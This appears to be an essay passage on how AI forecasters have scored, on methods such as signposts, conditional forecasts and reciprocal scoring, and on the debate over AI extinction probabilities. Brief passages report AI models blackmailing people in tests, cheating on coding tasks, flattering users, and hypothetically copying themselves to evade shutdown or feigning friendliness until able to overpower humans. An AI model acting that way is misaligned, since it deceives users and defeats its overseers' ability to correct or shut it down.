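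Former members can often help outsiders understand a group, because they know which doubts people voiced only in private. Brennan found people from Leverage and Black Lotus who were willing to talk about what had gone wrong, but reports that the Zizians have no former members.

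## How believers and sceptics have scored on AI forecasts

If strong hopes or fears about AI spoil people's judgement, the most fervent forecasters should have the worst records. The main evaluations of AI forecasts test this only indirectly, because they group people by profession, by how soon they expect machines to match humans, or by how much they worry about AI, and not by religion or devotion. Someone can expect human-level AI by 2030 without holding anything sacred. But critics who call AI believers a cult usually mean people who expect human-level AI soon or give a high probability of doom, and some of those people's forecasts can now be checked.

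### What forecasters expected in 2022

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, and by 2025 the organisers could score 38 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

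| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures favour the experts' view of AI, but less strongly than they might seem to. In each row the experts' probability is two to four times the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four probably occurred because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone.

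Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and clean energy, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

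Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, so predicting little change was often right, though it would have been badly wrong on the AI tests.

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress. This is surprising because superforecasters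 are known for changing their minds, and it suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars does not fully carry over to AI.

### Eighteen months in which AI beat most forecasts

Todd scored forecasts for the period from early 2025 to October 2026. He had a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and readers had accused him of believing company hype. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Todd calls this a small error, although some things took three times as long as the leaders had promised.

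Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow. In August 2025 he joined a panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the top quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected 60% or more on the hard version of that test, even by 2030.

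Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the change didn't last. He also misread the curve, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12% rather than one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

The largest errors were about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of managing this by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was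 one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

In each of these cases the sober-sounding forecast was the wrong one. Anyone who discounted the faster forecasts because they resembled prophecy would have become less accurate. Tone is therefore a poor way to choose between forecasters. Excitement isn't a good sign either, since Kurzweil was just as confident about lifespans.

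One bold success does not show that a forecaster is calibrated either. Suppose that one person's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time and another's come true only 30% of the time. A single success is three times as likely from the first person as from the second, so it is modest evidence of calibration. Nine successes in ten independent 90% forecasts would be about 2,800 times as likely from the first. Schmidt deserves credit for being right when so many specialists were wrong, but a reader would need many more of his forecasts, with probabilities attached, before trusting his next one because of his record.

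Scores also depend on the period they cover. When AI is beating expectations, the people who predicted the fastest progress will look best, whether they had good reasons or simply predict fast progress every year.

### The record of AI 2027

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, improves very quickly and puts humanity in danger. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. Later in 2026, the project put the pace at 70–90%, or 13 to 17 months for each year.

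Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn by September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. People who expected AI to threaten humanity had therefore described its near-term progress better than most superforecasters did. They also published a grade showing that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, while Chase was not as open in his press releases about the dates he had missed.

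But the authors graded their own work, and comparing the pace of events with the scenario doesn't measure calibration. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they thought reality would probably be slower. The predictions that can be checked so far are also the least dramatic. A scenario can get two years of test scores and revenue roughly right and still be wrong about what happens when AI automates research.

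Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* is another bold forecast that can't be fully scored yet. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for predicting that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because two Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It leaves his central claims open, including artificial general intelligence by 2027 and superintelligence in the 2030s.

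### Early dates and narrow ranges

The most direct comparison of people who expect advanced AI sooner with those who expect it later comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, views that a critic would liken to religious belief.

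Their median forecasts of test scores were fairly good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's "bullish" forecast for a year later was lower than this. They predicted 88% on a software engineering test, slightly above the actual 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, well below the actual 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores because those would draw scrutiny.

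Respondents who expected the machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on average than the rest (−0.014 against +0.059), on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time, so expecting the machines sooner did no detectable harm to scores. But 90% of the respondents expected the machines by 2040, and most came to the survey through one organisation's newsletter and social media posts. The survey therefore compared people who expected a transformation soon with people who mostly expected it slightly later, and it included few real sceptics.

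Overconfidence may be a more general problem than fervour. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports on readers who answered 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, they gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer. It was too early to grade them, but Carlini noticed that many of the ranges did not overlap. If half of the readers say 10–30% and the other half say 60–90%, at least half must be wrong. He found that at most half could be right on a question about programming contests, and that the ranges were too narrow on all the other questions too. He saw the same overconfidence in people who thought AI would soon take everyone's job and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

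Epoch AI's respondents did better than Carlini's readers. Some of them gave 80% intervals, which contained the true value about 77% of the time across all seven questions, close to the expected 80%. The figure ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for the software engineering test. But fewer than four in ten of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI's respondents were also forecasting only a year ahead, compared with at least two years for Carlini's readers.

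### Money, jobs and growth

A person can be right about how good AI will become and wrong about what it will do to the world. Hanania makes this distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* and says people who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right. He then asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Many people who predicted a transformation predicted those too, and their success in forecasting test scores should not also count as success in forecasting economic effects.

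Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or national output. He and most other forecasters had expected this. The sober view was right about this, which is easy to overlook amid stories about amazing mathematics.

Revenue, however, grew much faster than even enthusiasts expected. The median respondent in Epoch AI's survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence reported that its author's forecasts in the same survey were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. Superforecasters on Todd's panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

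High revenue and a nearly unchanged economy are compatible, because $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. The revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but not that a transformation is close. Anyone who says the wider effects are merely late should be able to say how much longer people will have to wait, as Hanania asks.

Forecasters made the opposite error about the public. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it.

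### Forecasts of catastrophe

Forecast scores cannot yet show who is right about catastrophe. The most relevant resolved questions in Epoch AI's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, and they concerned a company's risk ratings rather than actual disasters.

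Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk of disasters directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

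When the institute compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with beliefs about long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the short-term record doesn't favour either side. One reason may be that the two sides disagreed little about the short term. A reader of the announcement quotes the full report as finding "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI. If both sides make the same forecasts for 2030, the results can't show which side is right about 2100.

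*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) provides the tournament's best evidence on conviction. The people most convinced of AI's dangers made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The incompatibility view also predicts this pattern, since a commitment should distort forecasts most where no one can check them.

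The extreme forecasts could have a more innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary predictions for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The experts' mistake about other people's views is harder to explain this way, although it may come from the people they spend time with. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters were just as hard to persuade, keeping their low estimates of AI risk through four months of argument. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance to a mathematical result that AI achieved three years later.

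The estimates may also depend on whether the question asks for odds or percentages. Another reader of the announcement cited a survey in which members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it used percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, because the experts had mostly thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enough to erase the difference between 1% and 6%.

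The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09, because both groups expected a no.

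## Ways to discipline predictions that are hard to test

In 2030, anyone will be able to check whether Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, but there is no similar check for "superintelligence will save us" or "superintelligence will kill us", which matter far more to believers. Researchers have developed several methods for disciplining such predictions, and believers must do much more to follow some of them than others.

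### Why waiting is not enough

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of AI doom with an estimate by John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure by adding up the same records. No comparable records exist for superintelligence. It can arrive for the first time only once, so the outcome will provide little evidence about whether a forecaster's 30% chance of doom was sensible, and the forecaster may not live to see it.

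Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score, because nobody would be left to score them if they came true. If humanity survives, a forecaster's penalty under the Brier score is the square of the probability she gave to extinction. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say 0%, whatever she believed. A promise of salvation without a date is hard to score because it could always come true later.

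### A date and a definition

The first remedy is to write down what would count as success and by when. The organisers of the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity tried to do this, and the forecasts they collected varied greatly with the definition. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060. The question defined this as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a particular Atari game. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. A journalist could therefore cite the same group as evidence that experienced forecasters expect powerful AI within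 decades or that they doubt it.

The survey also contained an error that could be found without waiting for the outcome. The superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. An event cannot be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. Checking for contradictions like this is one of the few tests that work on forecasts about the distant future.

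Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which the questions people can settle soon and clearly are often not the ones they care about. They recommend asking both rigorous and relevant questions. A devout forecaster could turn "superintelligence by 2035" into a rigorous question by publishing a list of tasks on which one AI system must beat the best human specialists by 31 December 2035. She could also name the judges now and include someone who expects her to be wrong.

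### A devout forecaster's signpost

Suppose this forecaster believes that superintelligence is part of God's plan and assigns a probability of 0.7 to its arriving by 2035. She names a signpost for 2030, an AI system that runs a large research programme for a year without human direction. She thinks the signpost has a probability of 0.8 if superintelligence will arrive by 2035 and 0.4 if it won't.

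Her overall probability of seeing the signpost is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68. If she sees it, her credence should rise to 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82. If she doesn't, it should fall to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.68 × 0.56/0.68 + 0.32 × 0.14/0.32, or exactly the 0.7 she started with.

Now suppose 2030 passes without the signpost, and she decides that God is testing the faithful and stays at 0.7. If she would always have responded this way, her later credence could only have been 0.82 or 0.7, with an expected value of about 0.78. She therefore expected to become more confident, on average, before she had seen any evidence, and should have been at 0.78 already.

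If her excuse is right, and the absence of the signpost she hoped for is no evidence against superintelligence by 2035, then the signpost must be equally likely whether or not superintelligence is coming by then. Seeing it would therefore have been no evidence for superintelligence either.

The error grows quickly when she repeats it. Suppose she names five signposts with the same probabilities, each independent of the others given whether superintelligence is coming. If it isn't coming, she should typically see two of the five. Seeing two appear and three fail should lower her probability that it is coming from 0.7 to about 0.26, but if she counts the two and excuses the three, she will raise it to about 0.90.

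Some explanations for a missing signpost are legitimate. If a war has closed the factories that make AI chips, the missing signpost is weaker evidence against her prediction, because the war would probably have prevented it either way. But the war also makes superintelligence by 2035 less likely, so her credence should still fall.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing several signposts that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other, so that a single event, such as a chip shortage, cannot make them all fail.

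### Conditional forecasts

The figures 0.82 and 0.44 are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that one thing will happen if another does. If she writes both down before 2030, others can compare them with what she says afterwards.

Conditional forecasts also help people find out which questions would change their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it would fall to 15.7%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these estimates also average to 20%. If her estimate would stay at 20% whatever the answer to a question, that question doesn't matter to her forecast, even if it gets a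 lot of news coverage.

Readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may expect more deaths in a future with a mandate, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, someone might think a catastrophe more likely in a future with strict AI laws because she expects governments to pass them only after serious accidents. An opponent of regulation could not fairly cite her forecast as evidence that the laws are dangerous.

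### Predicting the other panel

Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcome. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two independent groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and winning a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, their best strategy is to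 do it too.

In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters who used reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. Both groups did better than people with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 American pandemic policies by their expected effect on deaths. The organisers of the 2022 tournament later used reciprocal scoring for their long-run questions.

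That is good evidence that the method works on ordinary questions, but it may work less well on extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extra work may not make forecasts more accurate when there is so little evidence to find. Forecasters can also look up the median from the previous tournament and stay near it. This problem would be worse if both groups came from the same church, since each could predict the other's answer from the creed.

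Private information is another difficulty. If a forecaster finds an obscure article that nobody else has read, she scores best by ignoring it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. But a larger team doesn't help with a private revelation, because the other members can't find it. A believer who thinks she has had one would score best by setting it aside and predicting what other people will say, without changing her own credence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking forecasters for both their own answer and their prediction of the other group's. A large gap between the believer's two answers would at least show that she thinks she knows something others don't, and someone could ask her what it is.

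### Eight weeks of argument

Forecasters can also learn from people who disagree with them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it. It published the results in March 2024. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

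Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and in paired video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. The table gives their median answers.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
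| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Few of these changes came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the growing response from governments and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention.

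The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might bring the two sides together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if a group found that AI could do these things, but thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding.

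This stubbornness does not prove that either side was dogmatic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because the possible later estimates have to average 0.1%. Both sides also had reasons for their initial estimates. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction.

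They also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people who already agreed with the group would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Learning from people whose reasoning one trusts is sensible, but a group can stay wrong for a long time if everyone in it waits for the others to change their minds first.

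Some impressive achievements turned out to be poor indicators of catastrophic risk. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. AI has since solved such problems, but by the participants' own figures this should barely change their estimates of catastrophe. The exact rankings are unreliable because the group was small and participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions.

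In August 2024 the institute published a method for finding better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 AI experts to connect informative questions in simplified networks of probabilities. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) then invited the public to forecast whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, along with four nearer-term indicators. Later forecasters can use these public indicators, though how much weight each deserves remains unsettled.

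Debate seems to change more minds when opponents can run an experiment. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory held. The two groups arguing about AI could not run an experiment to test their predictions about 2100.

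### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on these numbers. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. She can use past cases, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. She can rely on a theory, as astronomers do when they use the frequency of small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, in which case her estimate may be no more than a feeling expressed as a number.

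The forecaster's record does not help much either, they argue, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and errors about very rare events barely affect scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

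That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Nobody has answered that many, so the point holds for disagreements between, say, 0.01% and 1%, but it is weaker for larger ones. If a calibrated person gave a 25% chance to each of 20 independent disasters, the chance that none of them happened would be only about three in a thousand. It would still be hard to find 20 disasters that are enough like this one.

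They also suspect that in the AI safety community, stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. If so, some of the estimates express loyalty, and averaging them would not correct for that. They offer no direct evidence, and more than half of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates. But the institute reported those estimates under invented names, so participants had little to lose by lowering them.

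The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the two men of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. This is unfair, because they accept that people can give probabilities to unique events and object only to basing policy on these particular ones. Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that such probabilities can still be useful for policy and complement other tools such as scenario planning. A government that refuses to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and its critics then find it harder to learn what it assumed.

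Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know that. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation largely avoids this problem, because they want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The estimates matter most for policies that would be worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.1%, but the two sides' estimates are so far apart that an average would mostly reflect how many people from each side took part.

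Someone may give a catastrophe a low probability because she expects governments to prevent it, but her low estimate would be a poor reason for governments to do nothing. A useful forecast would give one probability with a particular safeguard and another without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the milestones are defined meaningfully. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

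### The charge of theology

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and say that the best-known case for AI doom is closer to theology than to science. That case comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They argue that AI trained by present methods will acquire strange goals and, once powerful enough, kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an interest in rejecting this argument, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

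They object that this theory makes no clear predictions about current AI systems. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training taught it to seem friendly, so its behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The reply does resemble the defence of Flew's undetectable gardener. But the cookie case differs because people have long experience of coworkers sharing food and no experience of AI systems that could overpower humanity.

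Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to behave differently before and after it can defeat humanity. Weak systems will mostly seem friendly whether they or Barnett and colleagues are right, so present good behaviour has a likelihood ratio fairly close to 1, and neither side should claim it as strong support. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is falsifiable in principle, because it is wrong if someone builds a superintelligence by present methods and people survive. But that test comes too late to guide the decision about whether to build one. This doesn't make the theory false, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of it.

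Barnett and colleagues sometimes read the evidence just as flexibly. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human behaviours and so support the view that AI has human-like drives. It is hard to think of a misdeed that Barnett and colleagues could not explain this way, because people have done so many terrible things. Both sides would need to say beforehand which behaviour would count as alien.

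Barnett and colleagues discuss the theory as well, although a forum reader objected that they were insisting on one kind of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network, so training should control the result more closely. They also expect a long middle stage in which AI can resist control in some situations but cannot take over the world, giving engineers time to find and correct problems.

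One signpost would be whether today's safety fixes still work on much more capable systems. Engineers could record how well the fixes work now and test them again on those systems. Barnett and colleagues should expect most of them to hold or to need only modest repairs, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect more of them to fail as systems gain the power to resist. The result would not settle what a superintelligence would do, but each side could say now how much it would change their view.

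### What a believer can agree to

Someone with a sacred goal, such as protecting human life, can use all of these methods without giving up the goal. But if she holds a particular policy sacred, she may refuse conditional forecasts, because they could show that the policy would not help.

A sacred prediction is harder to test. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a technological transformation is likely from those who think it inevitable. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the singularity was coming, but that the route to it was unpredictable and unimportant. A person who thinks this cannot easily name a signpost, because she would not count any missed step as evidence against the singularity. She may also refuse to estimate how likely the signpost is if the singularity never comes, because imagining that feels disloyal.

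She could use Jensen's distinction and treat the promise as God's and the date as her own estimate. She can then test "by 2035" as strictly as anyone else, provided that she says the date is her estimate before it passes and doesn't use her certainty about the promise to support it. She hasn't accepted the test if she would respond to a failed prediction by moving the date to 2045 with the same confidence.

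Reciprocal scoring is probably the easiest method for a believer to accept, since she can predict what others will say without admitting doubt, but it disciplines her own beliefs the least. A debate with opponents may be the hardest, particularly in a group that punishes people for dwelling on forbidden thoughts, because she would have to state the case against her faith well enough to satisfy someone who holds that view. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes a gentler exercise that she could do alone, in which a person takes someone else's chain of questions and fills in her own probabilities.

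Followers of a sacred authority may need permission to use any of these methods. The test is worthless if their leader or chatbot decides afterwards whether a signpost has appeared, so they would have to let an outsider judge, and some will refuse. They may also refuse to give a probability at all. That is consistent if they regard their belief as trust rather than a forecast, but then they should not ask other people to plan around the date they believe in.
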